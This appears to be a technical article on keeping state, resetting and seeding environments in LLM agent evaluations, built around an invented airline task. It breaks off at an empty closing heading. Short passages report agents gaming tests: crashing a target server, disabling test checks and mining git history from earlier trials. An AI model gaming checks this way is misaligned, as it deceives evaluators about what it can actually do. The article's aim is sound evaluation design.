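# State management and reproducibility in evaluation environments for LLM agents

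## What an agent evaluation consists of and the three kinds of state it keeps

An agent evaluation tests how well a large language model can carry out a task using tools, such as database queries or a command line. The model calls a tool, receives the result and chooses the next call, often for dozens of steps. Other software simulates the environment the tools act on, records the steps and scores the outcome. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), say that developers, users and independent evaluators use such scores to track trends in capability and inform decisions about real-world use.

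Information about a single run is stored in the simulated world, the evaluator's log, and the servers of the company that runs the model. These records can be inconsistent. For example, a log may contain a confirmation of a flight change that was never made in the airline's database, and an evaluator who scores only the log will count the run as a success.

### The parts of an evaluation

A *task* is one test with a defined starting state, instructions and success criteria. A *trial* is one attempt at a task by one agent, from a fresh starting state. Evaluators usually want several trials per task because model output varies from run to run. The *grader*, which may be code, another model or a person following a procedure, turns a finished trial into a score. The *evaluation harness* is the software that sets up tasks, runs trials, records them and computes scores. The *agent scaffold* is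 the software around the model that lets it act: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that calls the model.

These definitions closely follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, except for the definition of *transcript*, the record of a trial. Anthropic includes the model's reasoning in the transcript. Some providers don't expose raw reasoning, so it is safer to define the transcript more narrowly, as the harness's own record of messages, tool calls, observations, errors and timings.

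Much of the literature calls the scaffold a "harness", which makes it easy to confuse with the evaluation harness. The scaffold is part of what the test measures, while the evaluation harness is part of the measuring instrument. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested seven scaffolds (which they call harnesses) with ten models on the same 274 general tasks, using the same starting environments. GLM-5.3 earned full credit on 35.8% of tasks with one scaffold and 22.3% with another. They ran each combination only once, so chance may explain some of the gap, but a score for GLM-5.3 is incomplete unless it names the scaffold.

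### An airline task

In an invented example, an airline's support agent must move booking B17 from flight 201 to flight 305 and charge a $40 fee. The simulated world contains a small bookings table.

| Booking | Flight at the start | Fees at the start | Correct flight at the end | Correct fees at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B16 | 201 | $0 | 201 | $0 |
| B17 | 201 | $0 | 305 | $40 |
| B18 | 305 | $0 | 305 | $0 |

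The agent has three tools: `get_booking` reads a row, `move_booking` changes the flight, and `charge_fee` adds a fee. Its instructions include the airline's policy that every flight change costs 40 dollars and that the agent must have the customer's consent before charging anything. The table includes rows B16 and B18 so that the grader can check that the agent did not change them.

A second language model plays the customer. It follows an instruction that the agent never sees: the customer holds B17, wants flight 305, accepts a fee of up to 40 dollars, and gives the booking number only on request.

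The design is a small version of the airline tests in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which have 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and thirteen tools. *τ-bench* words each customer's instruction so that the policy allows exactly one final database. If the customer wanted only "a later flight", two competent agents could book different flights and leave different databases, and a grader that compares databases would fail one of them.

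### One trial, step by step

Six symbols are enough to describe a trial. The *environment state* s is everything in the simulated world that can affect later observations or the score. An *action* a is a tool call or a message to the customer, and an *observation* o is what comes back. The *context* c is the text the scaffold sends to the model on one call. The *provider reasoning state* h is the model's intermediate reasoning as its provider keeps it. T is the transcript. At step t:

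```
c(t)            = the scaffold's selection from the instructions
                  and the history up to o(t)
a(t), h(t+1)    = the model's output, given c(t) and h(t)
s(t+1), o(t+1)  = the environment's response to a(t) in state s(t)
T(t+1)          = T(t) with a(t) and o(t+1) added at the end
```

*MedicalHarness* (2026) has a similar loop, in which the scaffold builds the context, executes the action and decides when to stop, but it combines the history, the agent's plan, the files and the environment into a single state. This is convenient for describing a scaffold but too coarse for scoring, because the same symbol represents both the agent's plan to move a booking and the booking itself.

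The trial opens with o(0), the customer's request for a different flight. The first context, c(0), holds the policy, the tool descriptions and that request, and h(0) is empty. The agent's first action is a message asking for the booking number, and the customer replies that it is B17 and asks for flight 305. Next the agent calls `get_booking` and receives the row, which shows flight 201 and no fees. It then tells the customer about the 40 dollars and gets consent. The agent has now taken three actions, and the bookings table has not changed.

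The fourth action, a(3), calls `move_booking` with booking B17 and flight 305. The tool returns "moved", and in s(4) the row for B17 holds flight 305 but no fee, so a trial that stopped here would fail. The next action, a(4), calls `charge_fee`, which adds a 40-dollar fee to the row. The agent then sends a closing message, the customer ends the conversation, and the grader compares the table in s(6) with the correct one.

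The agent sees only observations of the state s, so *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) treats τ-bench as a partially observable decision process. The state has a database part and a customer part. The same database tool call on the same table always has the same effect, but the customer's replies are random because a model samples them.

An environment's state also includes parts that are not stored in database tables. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, rebuilt one recorded run in two ways inside AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. All the database rows matched, but the random-number generators were at different positions. The same password-reset call then returned the same response in both copies but wrote different rows. When they set both generators to the same position, the difference disappeared. This single case, with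 two paired repetitions, is enough to show that copying the database does not necessarily copy the whole environment.

### Where context, transcript and environment come apart

Suppose that, to save space, the scaffold keeps only the instructions and the last four entries of the history. When the agent is about to charge the fee, c(4) contains the question about the 40 dollars, the customer's consent, the `move_booking` call and its result. The customer's opening request and the row the agent looked up are missing from c(4) but remain in T(4). An auditor who assumes that the model had all of T in view will misjudge what information the model had. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of a hosted agent service, makes the same division under the heading "The session is not Claude's context window". In that service, the session is a log that only grows, kept outside both the scaffold's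 loop and the sandbox where the tools run. Messages that the scaffold drops from the context can be recovered only because the log has them.

Suppose `move_booking` has a bug and returns "moved" even though the write to the database fails. The transcript will contain "moved", followed by the agent's assurance that the customer is on flight 305. It accurately records what the tool returned and what the agent wrote, but B17 is still on flight 201. Anthropic uses a very similar example to distinguish what an agent writes at the end of a trial from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the same distinction to email, with a grader that checks the mock mail server's log instead of asking the model whether it sent the message.

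The table also can't show whether the agent asked before charging the fee, because the final rows would be the same either way. Only the transcript can show that. Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in τ-bench, where an agent can earn full reward for a return it issued without the customer's explicit confirmation.

The remaining state, h, includes the model's reasoning. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models states that "Conversation state and reasoning state serve different purposes", and its interface returns the reasoning only in a form that outsiders cannot read. On models that carry reasoning over from earlier turns, two calls with the same visible messages can therefore start from different reasoning states, and c and T won't show why the answers differ.

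The context is not a fourth store beside these. The scaffold assembles it afresh for every call and may then throw it away. The three things an evaluation has to keep apart are these:

| | Environment state, s | Transcript, T | Provider reasoning state, h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The harness sets the start; after that the environment's code changes it in response to the agent and the simulated customer | The harness alone, by adding to the end | The model's provider |
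| Who may read it | The grader, in full; the agent, only through its tools | The grader and auditors, in full; the agent, only what the scaffold puts in the context | The provider, in full; the evaluator gets at most a summary or a sealed block to pass back |
| How long it must last | From the reset until the grader has finished; copies of the start and end, as long as the transcript | As long as anyone may question the score | Until the last model call of the trial |
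| Which question it answers | What happened in the world? | What did the agent, the tools and the customer say and do? | How did the model get there? |

The grader must compute the score from the final environment state and the harness's record, never from anything that the agent can rewrite or that only the provider can read.

The first half of that prohibition needs care, because the agent's job is to change the environment. In the airline task, the agent can change the table only through `move_booking` and `charge_fee`, whose code it cannot edit, and it has no access to the correct rows, the grader or the log. An agent with a command line is harder to restrict because it can write almost any file in its workspace. The grader should read the files the agent had to produce, since they are the work under test, but a file in which the agent reports that all checks passed is just another claim.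 Harness-Bench (Yao et al.) uses scoring code that reads only final files and application state, and keeps the traces for analysis.

The second half excludes h because nobody outside the provider could check a score that depended on it, and the same grader could not run on another company's model.

### Why single-answer tests need this less

When a model answers a school mathematics problem, its response is both the outcome and the record. The model changes no tables and has no tool that could reach the grader. Such tests can still go badly wrong. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored one fixed set of answers to 1,319 problems with three rules for finding the final number in the text, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. Verma could discover this from the saved text alone, but rescoring the saved text of an airline trial would not reveal whether B17 moved.

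An agent's errors also carry forward. If it moves B16 by mistake at step 3, every later observation comes from a world with that mistake in it.

Tools also give an agent ways to earn a score without doing the work. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past transcripts for cheating. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, the agent succeeded in at least 4.8% of the logs by crashing the target server instead of using the vulnerability. A model that only returns an answer could not do this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the agent succeeded in at least 0.2% of the logs by disabling the checks inside the tests. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, names agent reliability, scaffold design and sandbox configuration as problems that agent evaluations raise beyond its general testing practices.

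### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Evaluators use the word for three different aims, and an evaluation can meet one while missing the others.

Repeating the starting conditions means giving a second trial the same s(0), instructions, tools and settings as the first. This is mostly an engineering task, and anyone can check it by comparing the two trials' files and database rows before the agent's first action.

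Repeating a trial exactly means getting the same actions, observations and states again, which is rarely realistic with a live model. Verma changed only the routine that computes attention, a core operation of the model, within one serving program, and the generated text changed on 39 to 55% of prompts. Small differences grow in agent trials. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that repeated trials of the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of their tokens, the word fragments a model generates.

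An evaluator can replay a run by executing the model's recorded actions again without calling the model, but reporting that a run "replayed" means little unless the evaluator says which results matched. Liu and Lu replayed 71 failed AppWorld runs and compared the printed output, the database changes and the verdict. With the recorded settings, 42 runs matched on all three, and most of the others differed only in the expiry times of login tokens in the printed output. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every recorded interaction, 68 runs matched on all three. On database changes and verdict alone, 66 runs matched without the resets and 70 with them. On the verdict alone, 70 matched either way.

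To reproduce a measured success rate, two batches of trials should give about the same share of successes, but their transcripts need not match. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico et al., 2026) explicitly adopts this statistical aim for agents that run power-grid simulations. It fixes the cases and the simulator, runs each model in ten sessions, and reports success rates. On one repair task, two models succeeded in all ten sessions and a third succeeded in nine. Ten sessions are too few to show that the third model is less reliable, but they can reveal an agent that succeeds only half the time.

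Even with a fixed starting state and a deterministic grader, the verdict on a single task can change between runs. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task will get the same verdict in three trials on only 52% of tasks (0.8³ + 0.2³), although its overall success rate can still be reproducible. *AgentRewind* (2026) used deterministic graders and tested eight combinations of model and execution strategy. Across these combinations, three runs agreed on between 48.8% and 90.2% of the 82 tasks. In the set-up with the lowest agreement, an outside monitor interrupted the agent's actions and added further variation.

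To find out why the airline agent charged the fee twice on Tuesday, someone needs a record of each action in that trial, and to choose between two agents, they need the agents' success rates. They will be misled in either case if booking B17 started one batch on flight 201 and the next on flight 305, because the agent had nothing to move in the second batch.

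## Building the starting state and resetting it between trials

If booking B17 is on flight 305 when a trial starts, a change from an earlier trial was not undone. To prevent this, an evaluator needs a list of everything in the environment state, a way to restore that state, and a check that the restoration worked. The list matters most, because anything missing from it will probably be missed by the reset and the check as well.

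### Listing the environment state

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* treats the file system, caches and mock services as part of an agent test's input. For tasks on a whole machine, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, add installed software, configuration and running processes. Anything else that counts as environment state belongs on the list too. These items are easy to miss:

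| Item | How it could change a later trial |
|---|---|
| Clock | If the airline waived the fee within 24 hours of booking, the correct final table would depend on the date |
| Caches | `get_booking` returns the row as it stood in the previous trial |
| Package index | An agent that installs a library gets a newer version than last week's agent did |
| Background processes | A script that the previous agent started is still writing to the table |
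| Simulated customer's memory | The customer gives the booking number unasked, because the last conversation is still in its context |
| Version-control history | An agent that can read the code finds an earlier agent's solution |
| Outside services | A payment service rejects the 40-dollar charge as a duplicate |
| Random-number generators and ID counters | The same tool call writes different rows |

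The reset also has to clear any notes the agent has saved for itself. These notes are part of the scaffold, but a leftover note about B17 can distort a later trial as much as a leftover row can.

### How one trial affects the next

Anthropic reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by examining the git history from previous trials. Git keeps earlier versions of files, so restoring the current files does not remove old solutions from the history. Anthropic does not quantify the advantage.

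Leftover state can also lower scores. Li and colleagues collected 198 end states from runs in which an agent declared its task finished although hidden tests still failed. They gave five models the original requests, starting from these states. On DeepSWE, a set of code repository tasks, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than from a clean start, and some rankings reversed. In most of the failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the models passed most of those tests when they started clean.

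Li and colleagues deliberately kept only failed attempts, so these figures don't estimate the effect of an accidental leak, which could also include finished solutions. The figures do show that leftover work affects some agents more than others and can change which agent looks better.

Trials that run at the same time can interfere with each other through shared resources. Suppose eight airline trials run on one machine, and five crash because it runs out of memory. Anthropic points out that such failures are not independent, because they have the same cause. The five crashes are also weak evidence about the agent. Starting each trial in a fresh container doesn't prevent this if the containers compete for the same memory. Each trial needs its own memory and processor limits, and the harness should log any process that the operating system kills.

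A resource fault doesn't always stop the trial. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) injected an out-of-memory error into a coding run in *Belayer*, their paper on a system for recovering from faults during agent training. The error reached the model as ordinary tool output, and the model treated it as a memory problem in the task. It changed its next action as a result, so the real bug stayed hidden. An evaluator who saw only the score would blame the agent for the effects of the injected fault.

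### Ways to reset

| Method | Speed and cost | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new container from a pinned image | Usually seconds once the image is on the machine | Mounted folders, databases outside the container, the host's clock |
| Restore a virtual-machine snapshot | Usually slower, with more storage for the disk and memory | Anything outside the machine; restored clocks may be wrong, and generators may repeat the same values |
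| Roll back a database | Fast when the trial changed few rows | Files, caches and processes; in some databases, the counters that number new rows |
| Call an explicit reset function | Often the fastest to run, but developers must update it whenever the environment changes | Whatever its author forgot |

A container image is a packaged file system from which the harness can start any number of identical containers. Pinning an image means identifying it by a hash of its contents, because a name such as "latest" may later point to a different image. Evaluators should build the image once and keep it, because rebuilding it from its recipe runs the installation commands again, and these may fetch newer packages.

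A database rollback works only if the whole trial runs inside one transaction, a group of changes that the database can cancel together. If `move_booking` commits its own change, the harness can't roll it back and has to reload a saved copy. The airline evaluation's table has only three rows, so the harness can reload all of it in a new container for every trial. A reset function that undoes individual changes would save almost no time and could miss a row.

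Some tasks need running processes in the starting state. A few of the states that Li and colleagues kept contained running virtual machines, which copying the files would not restore. For these tasks, they reran the recorded commands in a fresh environment and saved the result, including the running processes. For the repository tasks, they applied the earlier agent's changes without committing them, so the next agent did not see the commit history.

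The steps that end a trial also need a fixed order. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, takes a snapshot of the agent's files, halts its container, stops the simulator and tears down the build environment before starting the scoring environment. If the agent's container kept running, a process inside it could change things during grading. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks in workspace agents, exports the files, traces and service records before it removes anything. When its evaluators keep a container for debugging, they record it and exclude it from later runs.

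### Live websites and outside services

None of these methods can reset a server that someone else runs. An evaluator can record the server's responses, replace it with a mock, or accept that the server will change.

Recording a website's responses works well when the agent only reads pages. The harness saves each response and returns it whenever an agent makes the same request. If an agent words its search differently, the recording won't contain a matching response. The harness should then flag the trial, because silently fetching the live page would mix two versions of the website. Recordings also fail when the agent changes something on the site. For example, after the agent cancels a hotel room, the recorded page still shows the reservation.

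A mock is a small program that imitates the service and keeps its own data, so changes show up in later responses and the harness can reset it with the rest of the environment. *AgentS4D* sends its tasks' web, mail and messaging traffic through controlled services or run-specific projects that record requests and their effects. Its containers can still reach the public internet, so an agent that searches there will find material that differs between runs. Mocks also go out of date. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the engineering behind reinforcement learning, warns that a simulator can stay available while becoming less representative.

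Some evaluations, such as those of research agents, are meant to test performance on the live web. The evaluator then has to accept that the web will change between runs and report the run dates with the score. To compare two agents fairly, the evaluator should alternate their runs over the same days. Rerunning an agent later, with its code, model and settings unchanged, gives a rough idea of how much the web has changed.

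If the agent has written to an outside service, the harness may be able to reverse the changes. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for saving and restoring an agent's environment, puts a program between the agent and a database service. For each change, the program saves the old values of the affected rows and the keys of any new rows. To restore an earlier state, it reverses the changes, starting with the latest.

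Planarian rejects requests that it can't reverse, so an agent may get refusals that the real service would not give. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. Reversing a change may not erase it. For example, refunding a 40-dollar charge restores the customer's balance, but the statement may list both the charge and the refund.

### Checking that the reset worked

Before the agent's first action, the harness should write out the state as text and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The text needs a fixed order and format, because a database may return the same rows in a different order each time. Sorted by booking number, a clean airline table and one with a stale row look like this:

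```
clean:  [["B16",201,0],["B17",201,0],["B18",305,0]]
stale:  [["B16",201,0],["B17",305,40],["B18",305,0]]
```

The harness compares the new hash with the one stored with the task and does not start the trial if they differ. It should also keep the text, because the hash shows only that something changed, while comparing the two lines shows that the change is in B17.

A `loaded_at` column that holds the time of the reset would change the hash before every trial. This change is harmless if neither the agent nor the grader can read the column, so the harness can then leave it out of the hash. Listing the fields to exclude is safer than listing the fields to include, because the hash will then cover any column a developer adds later by default.

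Which changes are harmless depends on the purpose of the check. Li and colleagues ignored build outputs, caches and logs when they checked whether an agent had changed anything. That makes sense for finding runs in which the agent did real work, but it would be risky in a reset check, because a log or cache may contain the previous agent's answer. Liu and Lu's two AppWorld copies showed that hashing rows isn't enough either, so the hash should also cover the positions of the random-number generators.

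Running the tasks in two orders can reveal leftover state that the hash doesn't cover. Suppose a second airline task has the same starting table and the same correct final table, but its customer objects to the fee and agrees only after the agent explains the policy. The agent always completes the ordinary task and always gives up when a customer objects. A bug keeps the reset function from restoring B17.

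| Order of tasks | First trial | B17 when the second trial starts | Second trial | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer, then objecting customer | Pass | Flight 305, $40 in fees | Pass | 2 of 2 |
| Objecting customer, then ordinary customer | Fail | Flight 201, no fees | Pass | 1 of 2 |

In the first order, the agent looks up booking B17, sees that it's already on flight 305 with the fee charged, and tells the customer so. The final table is correct, so the agent passes a task that it can't do. With a working reset, the agent would score 1 of 2 in either order. The same stale row would fail an agent that moved the booking and charged the fee without looking first, because the second fee would bring the total to 80 dollars.

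Reversing the task list works well as the second order because it swaps every pair of tasks. A live model's results vary anyway, so one difference between the two orders may be chance. Replacing the model with scripts can remove this doubt. One script makes the correct tool calls in the first task, and another does nothing in the second. If the second task requires a change and the do-nothing script passes, the reset is broken. Neither test covers trials that run at the same time, so the evaluator should also run the scripts in parallel and check that the results stay the same.

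### Sessions in AlphaDiana

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for measuring agents on tasks with checkable answers, lets the evaluator choose what carries over between attempts. An attempt runs in a session, which provides its execution environment. With isolated sessions, simultaneous attempts get separate sessions where the environment software supports it, and AlphaDiana resets each session before reusing it. Under strict isolation, the whole run stops if a sandbox fails to set up. With shared sessions, attempts run one after another and may reuse a session, either within one task or across tasks.

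AlphaDiana controls the agent's files and its memory separately, so an evaluator can study memory without leaving old files in place. Zhou, Li and colleagues used it to test the effect of memory on Qwen3.5-27B with AIME 26, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Keeping memory improved accuracy with the scaffold OpenCode and reduced it with OpenClaw and ZeroClaw. This held whether the memory came from earlier attempts at the same problem, from other problems in the set, or from the previous year's set. The researchers also added instructions to use the memory, so retention alone may not explain the changes. Even so, an evaluator who forgets to clear memory may favour one scaffold over another.

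Shared memory also makes retries unsafe, because a retry would start with anything the failed attempt wrote to it. AlphaDiana therefore doesn't retry these attempts automatically. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), which tests how agents react to false accusations of error, uses Harbor, a framework that starts each trial in a fresh container. The study reruns a trial only if missing files or a framework failure left nothing to score, and never because of what the agent decided, since that would let an evaluator rerun disappointing trials until they passed.

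AlphaDiana makes `reset()` part of the interface between its runner and the software that provides the environment. That software may restore a snapshot, clear temporary directories, restart services or recreate the task's state. These actions reset different things. Clearing temporary directories, for example, leaves installed packages in place. In the interface code as printed, `reset()` has an empty default, so calling it does nothing unless the software defines its own version. Hashing the state before each trial would reveal the missing reset once the agent had changed something the hash covers.

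### Checkpoints and forks within a trial

A checkpoint is a saved point in a trial that the harness can return to, and a fork starts a separate continuation from a checkpoint. Both help most with long trials, where a crash near the end wastes a lot of work. In the training runs that Zhou, Hu and colleagues measured, the median run took 460.8 seconds. When they injected faults with a probability of 0.5%, the faults affected about 9% of runs because each run had many steps.

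Belayer requires a checkpoint to contain the logged context, the files and the running processes, all from the same completed action. Common tools each save only part of this. A log saves the context, a snapshot of the container's file layer saves the files, and a process checkpoint saves the processes. Git saves only some of the files and misses, for example, installed packages. Belayer saves all three parts together while the model is generating its next response, when no action is changing the environment.

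The airline task shows what happens when the restored table and context don't match. Suppose the harness crashes just after the agent has moved B17. It restores the table from before the move, s(3), but keeps the later context, c(4), which records the move. The agent then charges the fee, leaving B17 on flight 201 with 40 dollars in fees. Now suppose the harness crashes just after the agent charges the fee. It restores c(4) but keeps the table that already includes the charge, s(5). The agent charges the fee again, bringing the total to 80 dollars. Both trials fail even though the agent acted sensibly on what it could see. A full checkpoint of this task also needs the simulated customer's conversation, the clock, the positions of the random-number generators and, where the provider allows it, the model's reasoning state.

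A crash during an action is harder to handle. If the connection drops while `charge_fee` is running, the harness may be unable to determine whether the charge went through, and calling the tool again could charge the customer twice. It is safer to restore the last complete checkpoint and let the model continue from there. Belayer can do this because it relies on the sandbox to block all outside writes. Planarian also handles supported outside services. It waits for current tool calls to finish and blocks new ones while it saves. Guo and colleagues found that state management added 1 to 3% to completion time on system and database administration tasks.

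When Planarian rolls back, it restores the environment but keeps the agent's context, adding a description of the restored state and of what happened after earlier attempts from that point. The agent isn't misled about its current state, but it knows which actions failed. In a Mario platform game, an agent that could retry this way scored 15 times as high as one without state management. An evaluator who only wants to recover from a crash should therefore restore the old context too. If agents can roll back on their own, the evaluator should report this as part of the scaffold, because an agent without this ability can't roll back its mistakes.

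Forks are useful for studying a single decision. An evaluator could start ten continuations just after B17 has moved and count how many charge the fee correctly. Each continuation needs its own copy of the table, or ten correct charges would put 400 dollars on one booking. If an outside service can reverse changes but can't keep separate copies of its data, Planarian blocks the forked sandbox from using it, which can make the experiment impossible. The ten results can't count as ten trials of the whole task, because they all start from the same successful move.

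## Seeding the starting state and holding some starts back

A working reset puts B17 back on flight 201 before every trial, so every trial tests the same starting state. An agent tuned on that state may have learned little more than to move B17 to flight 305. Evaluators therefore generate many starting states, with different bookings, flights and customers, and withhold some from developers until the scored run. They can recreate any starting state exactly from its *seed*, a number that fixes the output of a pseudo-random generator.

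### What an environment seed fixes

A pseudo-random generator produces numbers that look random, but the same code with the same seed always produces the same sequence. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) used this in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* to build 1,800 tasks for web agents on ten imitation websites. Each task's seed is a single integer that determines all the randomly generated content, such as the products in a shop or the messages in an inbox. Once that content is generated, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

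A seed fixes only what the environment's code draws from the seeded random number generator. It does not fix the responses of outside services, the replies of a simulated customer played by a model, or the tested model's sampling. A new version of the code may generate a different bookings table from seed 7, so the evaluator should record the code version along with the seed.

### Why one shared stream fails

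Suppose the airline evaluation includes flight delays. At noon on the simulated clock, the environment draws a number between 0 and 1 for each flight and delays the flight if the number is below 0.2. It also draws a number on every `get_booking` call to set the tool's response time. All these numbers come from one generator, which produces 0.64, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.12 with the trial's seed. One agent looks up B17 once before noon, and another looks it up twice to be safe.

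| Draw | Value | Agent that looks once | Agent that looks twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | Time for the lookup | Time for the first lookup |
| 2 | 0.53 | Flight 201 is on time | Time for the second lookup |
| 3 | 0.71 | Flight 305 is on time | Flight 201 is on time |
| 4 | 0.12 | Not used yet | Flight 305 is delayed |

The second agent has to tell the customer about a delay, and the customer may then refuse the flight. The extra lookup used up one random draw and changed every later event. Over many seeds neither agent gains from this, because both still face a 20% chance of a delay on each flight. But the evaluator can no longer compare the two agents on individual starts. A developer who adds a second lookup to fix a bug may also see a failed trial pass only because the delay has moved.

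Giving each component its own random number generator fixes this case. The second lookup takes a number from the lookup stream, so the delay stream doesn't change. But separate streams aren't enough if a component draws numbers on demand. If the environment draws a flight's delay only when the agent first asks about that flight, an agent that asks about flight 410 before flight 305 will use up the number that would have gone to flight 305.

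It is safer to compute each draw from the master seed, the component and the event itself:

```
u(seed, component, event) = first 64 bits of SHA-256("seed|component|event"),
                            divided by 2^64

delay of flight 305:      u(7, "delay", "305")
first lookup of B17:      u(7, "lookup time", "B17,1")
second lookup of B17:     u(7, "lookup time", "B17,2")
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and its output is close enough to random for this purpose. Flight 305 now gets the same delay no matter how many lookups the agent makes or what it asks first. The event number must count only events of that kind, such as lookups of B17, because counting all draws would bring back the original problem. An event that needs many random numbers can use the hash to seed its own small generator.

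Two shortcuts for deriving component seeds cause problems. Some developers use the master seed plus 1, plus 2 and so on, but then the second component of world 7 and the first component of world 8 both use seed 9. Others use Python's built-in `hash` function, which by default gives different values for the same text each time the program starts.

Keyed draws keep only the random part of the world constant. If one agent takes the last seat on flight 305 and another doesn't, their worlds should differ from then on, because the agents caused the difference.

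### Turning seeds into a test set

To make a test set, the evaluator writes a generator that turns a seed into a complete start: the bookings table, the flights, the customer's instruction and the correct final table. Developers get the generator and a public range of seeds, say 1 to 200. The evaluator picks another 200 seeds and keeps them secret.

Some starts will be faulty. For example, if flight 305 is full, no agent can move B17 to it. A script that knows the correct answer should therefore complete the task from every start using the real tools, and the grader should pass the result. Chung and colleagues do this for all 1,800 tasks. They generate each world so that exactly one item matches the instruction, derive a shortest sequence of actions, and replay it both in the site's underlying code and in a real browser.

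A script of this kind can pass a start that no agent could solve. If the customer's instruction left out the flight number, the script would still choose flight 305, because it already has the answer. People who see the task for the first time are a better check. About ten people tried each game in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for agents, and a game was kept only if at least two of them solved it completely. Levels were also checked to make sure that random moves would not solve them more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for the deliberately easy opening levels.

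The two sets should also be about equally hard. Chung and colleagues plant distractors in many of their worlds, such as a product that matches the instruction except for a detail on its product page. Qwen3.5-122B found the right item in 78.2% of tasks with one distractor and 51.4% with three. The Claude agent's rate fell from 98.7% to 89.8%. If the held-out worlds contained more distractors, scores would drop even without overfitting, and more for some models than for others.

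For the airline, the evaluator can generate a large pool of starts, remove the faulty ones and group the rest by what makes them hard, such as delays or an objecting customer. The evaluator then randomly splits each group between two sets, so that both have the same mix. This should be done before any model runs, because removing starts later could favour a particular agent. If a held-out start turns out to be broken, the evaluator should remove it from every model's results.

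Evaluators should test every model on the same held-out starting states. If each model got a fresh random set, part of the difference between two models' scores would come from chance differences in how hard their sets were.

### New starts, new tasks and new domains

New starts from the same generator can show only so much. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, distinguish four levels of generality and argue that each needs its own kind of held-out sample. For the airline agent, the levels could look like this:

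| What the developers claim the agent can do | What the evaluator should hold back |
|---|---|
| Change flights at this airline on ordinary days | New bookings and customers from the same generator |
| Change flights when conditions differ | Starts from another mix, such as a storm that delays most flights |
| Handle airline support in general | New tasks, such as refunds and lost luggage |
| Do office work of many kinds | New domains, such as hospital appointments |

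Kapoor and colleagues warn that developers can take shortcuts unintentionally if the held-out set is inadequate. A public generator makes this easy because a developer can train on a million starts from it. The agent may then score equally well on public and secret seeds but fail when the airline changes its fee policy.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whose puzzles consist of coloured grids. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning, potentially millions of times. As evidence, the foundation cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's correct number-to-colour mapping, although the prompt didn't include it. This suggests that the model had seen a lot of the benchmark's data, but it doesn't show whether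 anyone targeted the benchmark on purpose.

The foundation also has a practical test of whether two games are different. If one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. Two airline starts with different booking numbers would fail, because one short script solves both. A start with a flight change and one with a lost suitcase would probably pass.

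### ARC-AGI-3's three sets

ARC-AGI-3 holds back whole games. Its 135 games come without instructions, and a player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

| Set | Games | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | The foundation and, during tests, the providers of the models |
| Fully private | 55 | The foundation and very few partners |

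The middle set is only semi-private because the foundation uses it to test commercial models over the internet. Each request sends part of a game to the provider's servers, where someone could store it and later train on it. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) used the same term for 100 tasks of the first ARC benchmark, for the same reason. ARC Prize requires providers not to retain the data under its testing policy, but acknowledges that tasks may leak over time. ARC Prize plans a new benchmark version roughly every year, and it keeps web search off because a search could send a task onto the web.

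The policy also calls for tracking the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private games have leaked. The gap is hard to interpret for ARC-AGI-3 because the foundation's paper describes the public games as easier, while the policy describes them as harder, with higher scores expected on the semi-private set. The policy also counts scores within 15 points as "in good agreement", so a leak that raised semi-private scores by ten points might not stand out.

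Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games: ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tried the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. A scaffold from Duke University let the model run Python code to search its history of moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35.

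TR87 is not one of the three games the researchers worked on, though The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* calls it known and BP35 unfamiliar. The foundation likewise concludes that success on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones. If the researchers hadn't seen TR87, however, the scaffold carried over to one new game and failed on another. The games also differ in difficulty. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 6 of 12 people solved TR87 and 2 of 14 solved BP35. The result still shows that a scaffold can help enormously on one game and not at all on another, so a high score on a few chosen games is weak evidence about the rest.

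The foundation does not report public-set scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. NVIDIA reports a perfect score on the same 25 games for its agent system AVO. AVO may well be a strong system, but only testing it on unseen games could show how well it generalizes. Semi-private scores also depend on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

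### Testing for overfitting

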